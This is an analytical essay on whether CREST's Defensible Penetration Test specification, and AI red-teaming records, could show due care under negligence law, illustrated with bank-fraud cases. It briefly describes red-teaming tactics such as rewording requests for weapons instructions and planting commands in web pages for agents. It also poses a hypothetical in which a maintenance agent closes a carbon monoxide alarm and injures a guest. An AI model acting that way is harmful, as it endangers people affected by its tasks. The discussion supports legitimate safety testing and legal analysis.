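# CREST's Defensible Penetration Test and AI red-teaming as evidence of due care

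## Penetration tests, AI red-teaming and the question of due care

The CREST Defensible Penetration Test is a specification for how a firm should plan, carry out and sign off an authorised attack that tests the security of a client's computer systems. Its publisher, CREST, is an international non-profit membership body that accredits cybersecurity firms. It began accrediting penetration-testing firms in 2006 and assessed more than 300 of them over the next fifteen years. CREST announced the specification in August 2022 in the press release *CREST Defensible Penetration Test Released* (2022), published in Dark Reading. In the June 2023 edition, CREST (2023) aims for a test that is conducted in a commercially reasonable way and should withstand legal challenge.

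Developers of artificial intelligence run a related exercise called AI red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully. If someone is hurt and sues, the developer may want to use its red-teaming records to show that it took due care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in its position. Whether a published standard like CREST's would help depends on how such tests work and on the law of negligence.

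### Penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt by skilled testers to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *Penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven definitions. In the most detailed, from 2008, evaluators mimic real attacks with the tools that attackers use, and mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the exercise to a doctor's check for high blood pressure before it does any damage.

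*A guide for running an effective Penetration Testing programme* (Creasey, 2017), published by CREST, divides a penetration test into steps. The testers research the target, identify vulnerabilities, exploit them to see how far they can get, and report their findings. The client then fixes the weaknesses. The target is most often a web application or the servers and firewalls behind it.

Clients often confuse this with a vulnerability scan, in which automated tools search a system for known faults such as a missing security patch or a setting left switched off. The scan only lists these faults. Nobody tries to exploit them, so the client does not learn which ones an attacker could use to break in. A security audit instead compares an organisation's policies and controls with a written standard such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Creasey warns that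 systems which comply with such standards may still not be technically secure, since most of the standards do not describe penetration testing in any depth.

The market has not distinguished clearly between these services. Knowles, Baron and McGarr found in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* that the main failures occurred at the beginning and end of engagements, leaving clients with ambiguous and inconsistent services. CREST's specification addresses both stages with requirements for scoping (agreeing what the test will cover) and sign-off.

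Creasey lists several limits of even a well-run penetration test. It covers only the target the client selected, at one point in time, and may miss weaknesses. Legal or commercial considerations can narrow it further. Organisations also reported that one of their main difficulties was the assumption that their systems would be "secure" once they had fixed what the testers found.

### AI red-teaming

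The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. It reached AI much later. Less than a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

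AI red-teaming is a structured search, by people or programs acting as adversaries, for inputs or situations in which an AI system behaves harmfully. NIST defines the term similarly and adds that the work often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the system's developers. With a chatbot, testers might spend days rewording a request for weapons instructions until the model provides them. With an agent, a system that can act through other software such as email or a web browser, they might hide a command in a web page and check whether the agent follows it.

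A penetration tester would first notice that an AI model behaves probabilistically. A server with a misconfigured access control will usually let the tester in again the next day, but a language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, so an AI red-teamer often finds a failure rate rather than a specific fault. The causes are also harder to find. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, while AI models fail in ways that people do not predict and often cannot explain afterwards. Many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues concede that conventional security has a few such weaknesses too, such as the Spectre flaws in modern processors, which engineers manage by layering safeguards. This situation is closer to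 normal for AI developers, who will often have to decide whether to release a system they know they can only partly repair.

The harms also differ. Conventional testers worry mainly about damage to the organisation that owns the system, such as stolen data, corrupted records or a service that goes down. AI red-teamers look for these too, but also for dangerous advice, damage to a user's mental health, help with attacks on other people, and actions by an agent that its developers never intended. Such unintended actions need no intruder, and Sinha and colleagues write that the software itself is presented as the adversary. Many of the people at risk never bought anything from the developer, so their natural remedy is a claim in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for civil wrongs.

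There is some dispute over whether AI red-teaming can adopt the rules of penetration testing. Sinha and colleagues think it should, because an attacker takes the weakest route into a system, whether it runs through a model or through ordinary code. They draw on a review of 69 papers on cybersecurity red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the preparation before an attack. Opponents reply that AI is different enough that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. The case for adopting the rules looks good for procedure, since any test needs an agreed scope and a record of departures from it, but it is weaker for interpreting the results.

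### Negligence and an example

Suppose a company releases an AI agent for managing blocks of flats, and a landlord connects it to the building's maintenance system. While working through a backlog of alerts, the agent closes a carbon monoxide warning as a duplicate, so no engineer comes. A tenant's guest breathes the gas and suffers lasting brain damage. The guest sues the company, which produces a report of the red-teaming that an outside firm carried out before release.

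The guest cannot sue the agent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so any liability must fall on the people and firms who built, deployed or used it. In California, a 2025 statute would also bar the company from using the agent's autonomy as a defence. The inquiry therefore turns to what the company did.

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Whether their models count as "products", which would bring in the special rules of product liability, remains an open question. Claimants are pleading both kinds of liability. According to the law firm Jones Walker, *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit filed in August 2025 after a suicide, alleges negligence and strict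 product liability. In February 2026, California coordinated roughly a dozen related suits into a single proceeding.

A claimant in negligence must prove four elements, which FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* lists as duty, breach, causation and damages.

*Duty* is the legal obligation to take care towards the person who was hurt. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* advises students to assume that a duty exists unless a special rule removes it, and notes that the judge generally decides the question. Duty is fairly easy to establish here because the guest was physically injured. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the claim might have failed at this stage if the agent had only cost the guest money or caused distress.

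*Breach* is the failure to take due care. The default standard is what a reasonable and prudent person would have done in the same or similar circumstances, so the guest cannot prove breach just by showing that the agent did something terrible. The company will use the red-team report to argue that it looked for dangerous behaviour before release, as a reasonable developer would.

*Causation* links the breach to the injury. The guest would have to show that proper care would have prevented the poisoning, and the company may blame the landlord or whoever serviced the boiler. The report could matter here too, if better testing would have exposed the agent's tendency to close alarms. Red-teaming has no bearing on *damage*, the brain injury and its costs, which doctors and accountants would assess.

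Since the guest has to prove breach, the company does not strictly need to prove that it was careful. It produces the report to answer the guest's evidence. Ramakrishnan would change that balance somewhat by letting a claimant who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned reach the jury without further evidence of breach. In a more aggressive version, the developer would then have to persuade the jury that it had taken care. A company in that position would rely far more heavily on its testing record.

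### The argument

The case for a CREST-like standard in such a suit rests on five premises.

1. It is possible to write down, in a published standard, what reasonable red-teaming consists of.
2. Courts accept compliance with such a standard as evidence of due care.
3. Red-teaming that follows the standard yields reliable information about the risk that materialised.
4. The testers were competent and independent enough for others to rely on their work.
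5. The developer acted on the findings and can put the report before the court.

*Conclusion:* compliance with the standard is evidence that the developer took due care.

Whether a test helps show due care is partly a question of law, and the answer will vary with the court, but much of it depends on the facts. Even if the standard is excellent and the judge is willing to admit it, the company could lose the benefit because it hired the wrong testers or ignored them.

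AI red-teaming has little settled practice to codify yet. Majumdar and colleagues report no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment criteria. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a field that lacks a coherent theoretical foundation and appears to aim at covering a system's entire "harm surface". No test of finite length can do that for a general-purpose model. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that a legal testing requirement without a shared definition would be wide open to interpretation. Standards bodies have started work on an international specification for AI red-teaming. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* describes it as covering terminology, risk identification, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. The German standards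 body DIN, in its listing *Artificial intelligence*, records it as a project begun in April 2025.

The third premise is easy to misjudge in hindsight. A court judges care by what a reasonable developer would have done before the accident, and a sound test can miss a rare failure, so the poisoning alone does not make the company's report worthless. But if the testers had spent all their time trying to trick the agent into leaking tenants' bank details, the report would be good evidence of care about data theft and almost no evidence of care about alarms. If instead they had caught the agent closing safety warnings, and the company had released it unchanged, the guest's lawyers would use the report as evidence against the company.

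A jury weighs evidence of due care with everything else it has heard, and may still find for the guest. People who favour testing standards sometimes want a stronger rule, under which compliance would defeat liability altogether. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) classifies policies on harm by AI agents in a way that helps distinguish the two approaches. The "stick" is conventional tort liability, under which compliance can count as evidence without any change to the law of negligence. The "carrot" is immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as third-party auditing, which would require a deliberate decision to give up some claims in return for better behaviour before harm occurs.

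The five premises, even if all true, do not justify giving a company immunity for testing its agent. A company can test its agent to a high standard and be careless elsewhere, for instance by selling it to landlords with no instructions about safety alarms. CREST makes a weaker claim for its own specification. It says that requesting the test could serve as an indicator of diligence in buying security services, and that undergoing it does not guarantee that an organisation is free from risk. Under a rule of immunity, the company would not have to compensate the guest in the example, even if a jury read the report and thought the release reckless.

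## What CREST's specification requires and what it leaves open

### Origin and authorship

The June 2023 edition of the specification seems to be the latest, and CREST's *Implementation & Procurement Guides* web page still listed it in July 2026.

In its introduction, CREST describes the shortcomings it found in three earlier documents. NIST's Special Publication 800-115, a 2008 technical guide to security testing, covered scoping, phases and the skills that testers need, but gave no clear way to measure those skills. A group of practitioners launched the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) between 2009 and 2011. The industry liked it, but the group struggled to keep it current and has not maintained it since 2011. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), published by the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), gives testers detailed technical guidance on web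 applications but leaves out scoping, sign-off and the testers' competence. CREST concluded that buyers still did not know how to procure a penetration test or what to expect from one.

CREST concedes that no single body has the right to define or police the term "penetration test", so it set minimum expectations only for a test that carries its own name. The specification is therefore closer to an optional product than to a rule for the whole trade.

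Rowland Johnson, CREST's president, drafted the specification. The credits list Steven Teppler of the American law firm Mandelbaum Barrett for "critical revision". Tom Brennan, who reviewed the text, chaired CREST's US arm and was also the law firm's chief information officer. The firm's involvement may explain why a technical document covers diligence and legal challenge at such length. Of the six advisers, five worked for security companies and one worked in internal audit at Goldman Sachs International. An opponent in court could point out that sellers of tests far outnumbered buyers, and that nobody on the list represented the public.

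### The three elements

CREST considers a test commercially defensible only if an accredited organisation carries it out, the people involved are competent and have signed a code of conduct, and everyone works to a defined specification.

To accredit an organisation, CREST examines its ownership, insurance, contracts, background checks, protection of client data, and quality control. It also reviews the firm's testing methodology, which the firm warrants it will follow in all its penetration tests. This process repeats every year. CREST has made its accreditation criteria public, and *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* (King, 2025) sorts those for penetration testing into six domains: preparation, scoping, execution, reporting, people, and tools. King writes for Sentrium, a member company whose director worked with CREST on the standard, so the article's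 praise for the standard is weak evidence of its quality, but the summary is useful. The standard requires firms to combine automated and manual techniques, which should make it harder to sell a bare vulnerability scan as a penetration test.

CREST does not prescribe a methodology. Two accredited firms could test the same system in different ways and both comply, provided that each followed the method CREST had reviewed. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes an optional accreditation module, launched in July 2026, for firms that use AI as a tool in their testing.

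CREST sets separate requirements for individuals. Everyone who scopes, delivers or signs off a test must hold a personal CREST ID and must have signed CREST's code of conduct within the previous twelve months. People without a CREST certificate can also get an ID. An appendix lists the qualifications CREST accepts, with 17 for scoping, 17 for delivery and fewer for sign-off. Some come from CREST's own examinations and others from rival examiners such as SANS and Offensive Security. Sign-off also requires level 5 on SFIA, an international scale of professional computing skills, while scoping and delivery require level 4.

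CREST's regional councils maintain these lists, so that a country with few CREST examinations can rely on other training. Some of the qualifications count only in the United Kingdom. CREST considers examinations without practical laboratory work a poorer measure of skill, and says it recognises them for scoping and sign-off but not for delivery. However, the 2023 lists for scoping and delivery are identical.

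### Scoping, delivery and sign-off

The buyer must first define its goals, which determine a suitable scope. The provider must then explain the full attack surface, meaning every place an attacker might get in. For a web application in the cloud, this includes the application, the infrastructure under it, the management layer, and the hardware and firmware. After that, the two sides agree on what the testers will examine.

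During delivery, the testers carry out the agreed work using the firm's accredited methodology. If the work departs from the plan, for example because the client's staff take a server offline or refuse access to part of the network, the provider has to tell the client and formally record the departure for the sign-off.

Sign-off is a formal attestation that the testers followed the methodology and covered the agreed scope. It must document any constraint that hindered the testing. If a constraint seriously threatens the integrity of the whole engagement, the provider should describe it to the client at this stage. The signatory vouches for the test but does not have to declare the system fit for use.

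CREST lists twelve items as the minimum contents of a report. Several help an outsider reconstruct what happened: the goals, the scope with its exclusions and restrictions, the full results, and a timeline of the main activities, with logs available on request. The timeline should record modified user accounts, programs the testers ran, and attempts to gain access, including failed ones. The client should also receive enough information to reproduce each problem. For every vulnerability, the report should include advice on fixing it and a severity rating under CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws.

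The report should also carry the symbol of the CREST test on its cover. It should give the CREST IDs of those who scoped and delivered the test, evidence that everyone involved was suitably qualified, and CREST's contact details for complaints. It should include a "statement of totality against the defined scope". CREST does not define this phrase, but it presumably means a declaration of how much of the agreed scope the testers covered.

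A compliant report is useful to a court because it records much of what the testers tried and what the client stopped them from trying.

### What CREST claims to defend

CREST defines a "Defensible Assurance Activity" as a penetration test offering commercially reasonable assurance that "the manner in which the test is conducted" will resist legal challenge. After an accident, a claimant might challenge the company that released the maintenance agent over its decision to buy the test, the conduct of the test, or the safety of the system. CREST's specification helps the company defend only the first two.

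CREST contrasts a buyer who picks the quickest, cheapest or simplest test with one who asks for suitable scoping and skilled people. It says that requesting a Defensible Penetration Test could indicate diligence. This is a modest claim, because evidence that a company chose a test carefully doesn't show that it read the report.

The definition itself covers how the test is conducted. If a client later complained that the testers had missed something, the testing firm could point to its accredited methodology, qualified staff and signed attestation. The client can also show that it relied on work done properly. But CREST does not define "commercially reasonable" or say who might bring the legal challenge or under which country's law. It defines "assurance" as "a statement intended to inspire confidence", which is not a guarantee that a court would agree.

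CREST does not claim that a tested system is safe. It notes that "secure" implies an absolute state that most practitioners think does not exist. Its *Code of Conduct* (2023) for member companies adds that accreditation prescribes the method and rigour of a service, but that CREST "does not underwrite the result".

One passage of the specification could mislead a buyer. CREST's examples of goals a client might set include positive assurance that nobody can disclose or modify an organisation's information without authorisation, and validation that a system can withstand an attack. A test of limited scope and duration could not establish the first. A client who copied these goals into a scoping document might receive a report that appears to confirm that the system is safe.

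Under CREST's specification, the provider should advise the client on fixing each vulnerability, but the client does not have to follow the advice or pay for a retest. A company that ignored every finding would still have undergone a CREST Defensible Penetration Test. In the carbon monoxide case, the guest's lawyers could accept that the company had bought a good test from competent people and still ask why it released the agent.

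### Weak points in the text

The agreed scope can be very narrow. In CREST's web-application example, the parties could test the whole environment or only one feature's authorisation function, which decides what each user may do. Either scope would comply if the provider had first explained the likely vulnerabilities elsewhere. Compliance therefore shows that the provider told the buyer about the wider risks, which the buyer may have chosen to leave untested.

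CREST left scope to the buyer and provider because the uses of penetration testing varied too much. One test might assess a mobile phone and another an aircraft carrier. CREST also wanted room for future developments in cloud computing, quantum technology and AI. Its working groups had considered prescribing specific components to assess and full coverage of every possible line of attack. They had also considered describing scope by breadth and depth. They decided against both approaches after what CREST describes as many hundreds of hours of meetings.

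This is a reasonable choice for a document that has to fit every kind of system, but it gives up much of what a court would want from a standard. CREST admits that buyers and providers may keep misunderstanding each other and that "market failure" may continue. Its partial remedy is the OWASP Verification Standard, an accreditation programme with more defined rules for scoping tests of web and mobile applications. CREST expected later versions of the specification to give more guidance on other areas, such as cloud services and industrial control systems.

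As another check on scope, the code of conduct requires member companies to challenge a client's unrealistic requirements or unreasonable expectations in writing. They must also object in writing, and spell out the likely consequences, if the client overrules their professional advice in a way that would result in danger or loss for the client. A client who insisted on a narrow test against advice should have a letter about it on file. But the duty covers danger or loss to the client, which leaves a gap for cases like the carbon monoxide poisoning, where the person who breathed the gas was a tenant's guest.

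The specification's definition of competence also relies heavily on the employer's judgement. A person is "competent" if the member company deems them appropriately qualified for the assignment, and if they are providing expert advice or a service that falls within the company's accreditation. The second condition describes the job more than the person. The appendix of accepted qualifications is more objective, since a court can check a certificate against a list. But CREST calls its examinations and others "indicators" of skill, and it does not say which prevails if a company considers someone competent who holds none of the listed qualifications. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* page explains that a company can gain accreditation without any CREST-qualified staff, because assessors also look at skills, experience and other qualifications. That is sensible for accrediting a firm, but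 it does not settle whether an individual tester without a listed qualification is competent.

The rules on who may sign off a test conflict. CREST's section on individuals says a suitably qualified individual must sign, and the appendix lists demanding requirements for doing so. The section on phases allows "a suitably skilled or qualified individual, or … a company officer". Under that wording, a finance director with no experience of testing could attest that the testers followed their methodology. The definition of sign-off requires a "Competent person" to sign. A provider can easily avoid the problem by having a senior tester sign, but if it relied on the looser wording, the other side would have an obvious reason to challenge the sign-off in cross-examination.

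Many of the provisions are weaker than they appear. CREST defines "must" and "will" as marking requirements and "should" as marking recommendations. It presents the report's twelve items as the minimum that must exist for a test to comply, but five of them use "should", including those on severity ratings and advice on repairs. Only the item on staff qualifications uses "will", and the other six use none of these words. A provider that left out severity ratings could therefore argue that they were only recommended, while a claimant could reply that they were part of a mandatory minimum. The specification is also inconsistent about the methodology, which testers "must" follow according to the summary of the delivery phase but "should" follow according to the fuller account on the next page.

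CREST also describes the document inconsistently. It calls it guidance in the subtitle, mostly a specification in the body, and a standard in a section on future versions. *CREST Defensible Penetration Test* (Meaker, 2022), the announcement on CREST's website, uses both "specification" and "guidance". A developer would prefer to tell a jury that it had met a standard, but the other side would point to the subtitle and to the executive summary, where CREST describes the contents as flexible but important recommendations.

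A disclaimer near the front states that the document is not legal advice and that CREST accepts no liability for what readers do with it. Technical guidance often includes such wording, which doesn't make the technical content less sound, but it means that the word "defensible" in the title is not backed by a legal opinion.

### Enforcement

CREST calls its code of conduct a "meaningful enforcement tool", and it has some force. CREST can suspend or expel a member company, remove it from the website, bar its consultants from examinations, and in some cases tell third parties about the expulsion. A buyer who suspects bad work can complain, and CREST aims to deal with most complaints within eight weeks. Its head of governance investigates under the chief executive's oversight. If necessary, CREST can ask independent experts to review its recommendations, but both sides must accept the experts.

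The code applies only where the contract mentions CREST. Member companies may do other work outside CREST's rules, provided they tell the client so in the tender or contract. A developer that hires a member company may therefore not have bought a CREST test, and would need to check the contract before claiming in court that it did.

CREST's complaints process would help little in a lawsuit over an injury. CREST takes complaints from clients and potential clients, or raises them itself, so the guest in the example could not use it. CREST also keeps what it learns from investigations largely confidential, and if legal proceedings have begun or are pending, it is unlikely to reach a final decision until they end. A judge would probably have to decide whether the test complied with the specification without a ruling from CREST. CREST does not sign off individual tests either. It recommends that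 providers give each test a reference number, which they can share with CREST during an annual review or a complaint.

### The specification in court

General web searches found no court judgment or regulator's decision that cites the CREST Defensible Penetration Test. The searches did not cover case-law databases, so an unreported or little-noticed decision may exist. On the available evidence, no court has yet considered whether a test that follows the specification is easier to defend than one that does not.

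The nearest case concerns penetration testing in general. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after a ransomware attack that affected about 6.6 million people. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that Capita had carried out 139 penetration tests in the year before the attack, none of them on the parts of its network that the attackers reached. The ICO found that Capita had breached data-protection law because it had not considered what personal data those parts held when it chose where to test.

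In August 2022, testers advised Capita to limit the powers of its domain administrator accounts, which control large parts of a network. Capita did not pass the advice on to the other companies in its group. In March 2023, attackers took over such an account within four hours of the first malicious download. The ICO found that Capita knew, or reasonably ought to have known, about the weakness.

The ICO was applying the UK's data-protection rules, and a negligence court might reason differently. But both of its criticisms concern decisions that CREST leaves to the client, namely which systems to test and what to do with the findings. Even if all 139 tests had complied with CREST's specification, Capita would still have been open to both criticisms. The ICO also cited published standards in judging Capita's security. Those listed by Alston & Bird include guidance from the NCSC and Microsoft,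 ISO 27001 and several American documents, but not CREST's specification.

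## Commercial reasonableness and reasonable care

CREST aims for a "commercially reasonable" test but does not define the phrase. The guest in the carbon monoxide case would have to prove a lack of reasonable care, and a developer might argue that the two standards are equivalent. American banking law is useful for checking that argument because legislators specified how to judge whether security is commercially reasonable, and courts have applied the rule in cases about stolen money.

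### The rule for fraudulent transfers

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that US states adopt with minor changes. Its Article 4A, which dates from 1989, governs electronic transfers that businesses make through their banks. It determines who bears the loss when a thief sends a payment order in a customer's name.

The bank normally bears the loss from a disputed payment order. It can pass the loss to the customer by showing that the customer authorised the order, but this rarely works when all the bank saw was a message on a screen. More often the bank relies on a security procedure, a method that it and the customer have agreed on for checking that orders are genuine. Under New York's version of the rule, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), the customer bears the loss even from an order it didn't authorise if the procedure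 is a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith.

To decide whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, a court considers:

- the wishes that the customer expressed to the bank;
- what the bank knew of the customer's circumstances, including the size, type and frequency of its usual orders;
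- the alternative procedures that the bank offered;
- the procedures in general use among similar banks and customers.

The judge decides commercial reasonableness, because the statute makes it a question of law. In an ordinary negligence trial, the jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care.

The bank has extra protection if the customer refuses a suitable procedure and chooses a weaker one. The law treats the weaker procedure as commercially reasonable if the customer agreed in writing to be bound by orders that pass it. Otherwise, the bank and customer have little freedom to change these rules by contract. New York amended the section effective June 2026 but kept all four factors.

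### Patco Construction

Patco Construction, a small property developer and contractor in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay its staff on Fridays. Its largest payroll payment was $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions ordered six transfers totaling $588,851.26 from its account. The bank blocked or recovered some of the money, but Patco still lost $345,444.43.

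The bank had bought the "Premium" version of a security product that scored each transaction for risk from 0 to 1,000. A score above 750 triggered the security questions. Patco's usual scores ran from 10 to 214. The first fraudulent transfer scored 790, came from an unfamiliar device, and went to people Patco had never paid. The thieves answered the questions correctly, and nobody at the bank looked at the score or called Patco.

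The questions had become much less effective in June 2008, when the bank lowered the payment size that triggered them from $100,000 to $1. Customers then had to answer the same questions for nearly every payment, which gave keyloggers (malicious programs that record keystrokes) many more chances to capture the answers.

The trial court found this security commercially reasonable, but the First Circuit reversed in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012). The judges stressed that the bank's failures together, rather than any single one, decided the case. The $1 threshold had made the risk scores almost useless, and the bank had applied it to every customer even though Patco's payments were regular and predictable. The bank also knew about keylogging fraud, having suffered at least two incidents that it attributed to keyloggers or insiders. Other banks in New England commonly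 gave customers devices that generated one-time passwords, or checked suspicious payments by hand. Patco's contract limited the bank's liability to gross negligence and to six months of fees, but the court still examined the security.

Patco did not win its money back on appeal. The court left open what obligations a customer has when its bank's security is inadequate, and the parties eventually settled, as Anderson (2013) reported in an interview with Patco's lawyer.

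### Choice Escrow

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until property sales closed. In March 2010 a thief used an employee's stolen credentials to send $440,000 from the company's account to Cyprus.

Choice's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered four safeguards: passwords, software that recognised the user's computer, a daily limit on transfers, and "dual control", under which a second employee had to approve each transfer. Choice declined the limit and dual control, and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of relying on one user. In November 2009, after a warning about this kind of fraud, Choice asked whether the bank could limit foreign transfers. The bank replied that it could not stop only foreign transfers, and recommended dual control again. Choice refused because one person was often alone in the office.

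In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that Choice had to bear the loss. Choice had argued that a person at the bank should have reviewed every order for irregularities. A bank executive testified that this was not feasible with roughly 400,000 checking-account customers, and Choice offered no contrary evidence. The judges also thought dual control would have suited Choice, since one employee could create an order in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon. They cited an official comment to Article 4A, under which a procedure need only be reasonable for the particular customer and bank, not the best available.

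When the thefts occurred, Choice's account was hardly better protected than Patco's. Both relied on passwords and on checks that a thief with the right malware could defeat. But BancorpSouth had offered Choice a safeguard against this kind of fraud, and Choice had understood the offer and refused it. Patco's bank had weakened its own security system and ignored the warnings the system produced. Patco says it never learned that the bank offered email alerts, but the bank disputes this.

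The standard is still hard to predict after two cases. Anderson notes that courts interpret Article 4A in widely different ways, and Patco's lawyer wanted legislators to drop a key provision on reasonable security.

### Why the federal guidance was useful in court

Both courts consulted guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US banking regulators agree on common principles for examining banks. The Federal Reserve circulated the guidance as *Interagency Guidance on Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2005). In *Choice Escrow*, both sides accepted that it set the applicable standards, and the court called it the "primary authority" on what security was in general use.

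The guidance came from the agencies that supervise banks, so neither side could easily dismiss it as a vendor's opinion. The regulators expected banks to conform by the end of 2006. The guidance was also specific. The agencies considered a single type of check, such as a password, inadequate as the only control on high-risk transactions. They explained how to combine something the user knows with something the user has, such as a card, or with a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. They endorsed no particular technology but told banks to assess their own risks and choose controls to match.

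The agencies warned that the standards for a "commercially reasonable system" could change as technology developed, and the Eighth Circuit took this into account. BancorpSouth's passwords and computer recognition met the 2005 guidance, but the judges thought that such checks alone may have been inadequate by 2010, and gave the bank credit for adding dual control. Regulators replaced the guidance in 2021, according to *Information Security* (2021), a bulletin from the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks. The law firm Sidley's *FFIEC Guidance on Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* describes the replacement as a set of examples that endorses no specific security framework, so it may be a looser standard. Under a New York statutory definition that took effect in June 2026, requiring orders to come from a known email or IP address is not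 by itself a security procedure, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-201*.

Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012), a law firm's note on the case, points out that the technology Patco's bank selected fully complied with the guidance. The bank still lost because of how it set up and used that technology. A developer that ignored a good red-team report would be in a similar position.

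CREST's specification also has a date and some specific requirements, but a private body wrote it, and it lets the buyer and provider set the scope. It would give a judge little help in deciding whether the testers looked for the right dangers. An AI standard would need statements as definite as the regulators' view of passwords, for example that testing an agent only against hostile outsiders is inadequate if the agent can silence a safety alarm.

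### Customers and strangers

Two recent lawsuits against Fifth Third Bank show how the legal questions change when the claimant is not a customer.

In May 2025 someone posing as a fraud-prevention officer at Hegira Health's bank obtained Hegira's login details, and its account was switched from dual authorisation to approval by a single user. The bank then processed 14 transfers worth about $2.09 million. A federal judge dismissed Hegira's suit against the bank in July 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit*, 2026). Hegira argued that the bank's risk scoring, alerts and holds should have stopped the transfers. But it had not alleged that it and the bank agreed to use these as security procedures, so under Article 4A the bank's failure to use them did not count against it.

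Marsha Martin had no account or agreement with Fifth Third. In 2022 a fraudster used false payment instructions to get her to wire more than $50,000 to his account there. She alleged that the bank knew he had used his accounts to defraud others. In February 2026 the Illinois Appellate Court revived her negligence claim, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Illinois supreme court to adopt no-duty rule* (2026). A court must consider how foreseeable and likely the injury was, how burdensome it would be to prevent, and what would follow from placing that burden on the bank, rather than look for an agreement. The law firm HeplerBroom observes in *Not My Customer, Not My Problem* that banks face the same test whether or not the claimant is a customer.

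Martin may still lose. Fifth Third has appealed, and the American Bankers Association has asked the Illinois Supreme Court to rule that banks generally owe non-customers no duty of care. The association argues that the vast majority of jurisdictions already take this view. The guest in the carbon monoxide case is better placed than Martin because the guest was physically injured, while Martin only lost money.

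A commercial standard can replace a customer's negligence claim. The First Circuit upheld the dismissal of Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already set the standard of care between bank and customer. Article 4A's drafters had weighed the interests of banks, customers and the public. No comparable statute sets the standard of care for AI agents.

### Two claimants and one agent

Suppose the landlord in the carbon monoxide case is a large company with its own technical staff, and it negotiated the scope of the red-teaming before the agent's release. The developer offered to test how the agent handles safety alarms. The landlord declined, to save money and time, and signed a statement that it understood the risk. The agent then closes the carbon monoxide warning. The guest has brain damage, and the landlord has to empty the building, loses rent and pays for hotel rooms.

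The developer has a good defense against the landlord. Article 4A does not cover AI agents, but if the contract promised "commercially reasonable" testing, a court could reason much as the Eighth Circuit did about Choice, because the landlord also knew about a suitable safeguard and turned it down. The test report would show that the developer delivered what the two sides agreed on.

The same documents would help the developer far less against the guest, who agreed to nothing. The developer might use the signed refusal to argue that the landlord should share the blame. But the refusal would also prove that the developer had thought of the danger and released the agent without testing for it, so the guest's lawyers would probably want to show the refusal to the jury.

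### The missing premise

The developer's argument would run as follows.

1. Informed parties in the trade would accept this testing for a deal of this kind, so it was commercially reasonable.
2. *Missing premise:* testing that is good enough for the parties is also good enough for everyone else the system could foreseeably hurt.

*Conclusion:* the developer took reasonable care.

The missing premise matters little when the parties understand the risk and bear the losses themselves. If a landlord saves money on testing and later loses rent, a court has little reason to give the landlord more protection than they chose. The premise can also hold for outsiders who face the same danger as the buyer. A landlord who lived in the building would want the alarms tested for personal safety, and the tests would also protect guests.

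It fails when the losses fall on outsiders whom the parties had no strong reason to protect. The developer and the landlord both save money by leaving out the alarms, while the guest bears the injury. The parties could be honest and fully informed and still agree on a careless test. The landlord has some incentive to consider guests because they might sue it too, but that incentive is weaker if it expects its insurer to pay or doubts that injured people will sue.

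The argument can fail even between the parties if the information was poor. CREST's specification requires the provider to explain the wider risks but sets no minimum scope. Article 4A has a stronger safeguard, since Choice's waiver would not have protected BancorpSouth if the bank had never offered a suitable procedure.

### Cost and feasibility

The developer's best reply is that negligence law doesn't demand every possible precaution either. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm (the Hand formula), and Illinois judges also consider that burden when deciding whether a duty exists. The comment to Article 4A describes commercial reasonableness as a "lower standard" only in comparison with the best available security, which negligence law also doesn't require. Article 4A is harder on the defendant in one respect, because the bank must prove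 that it followed the procedure in good faith, while a negligence claimant must prove breach.

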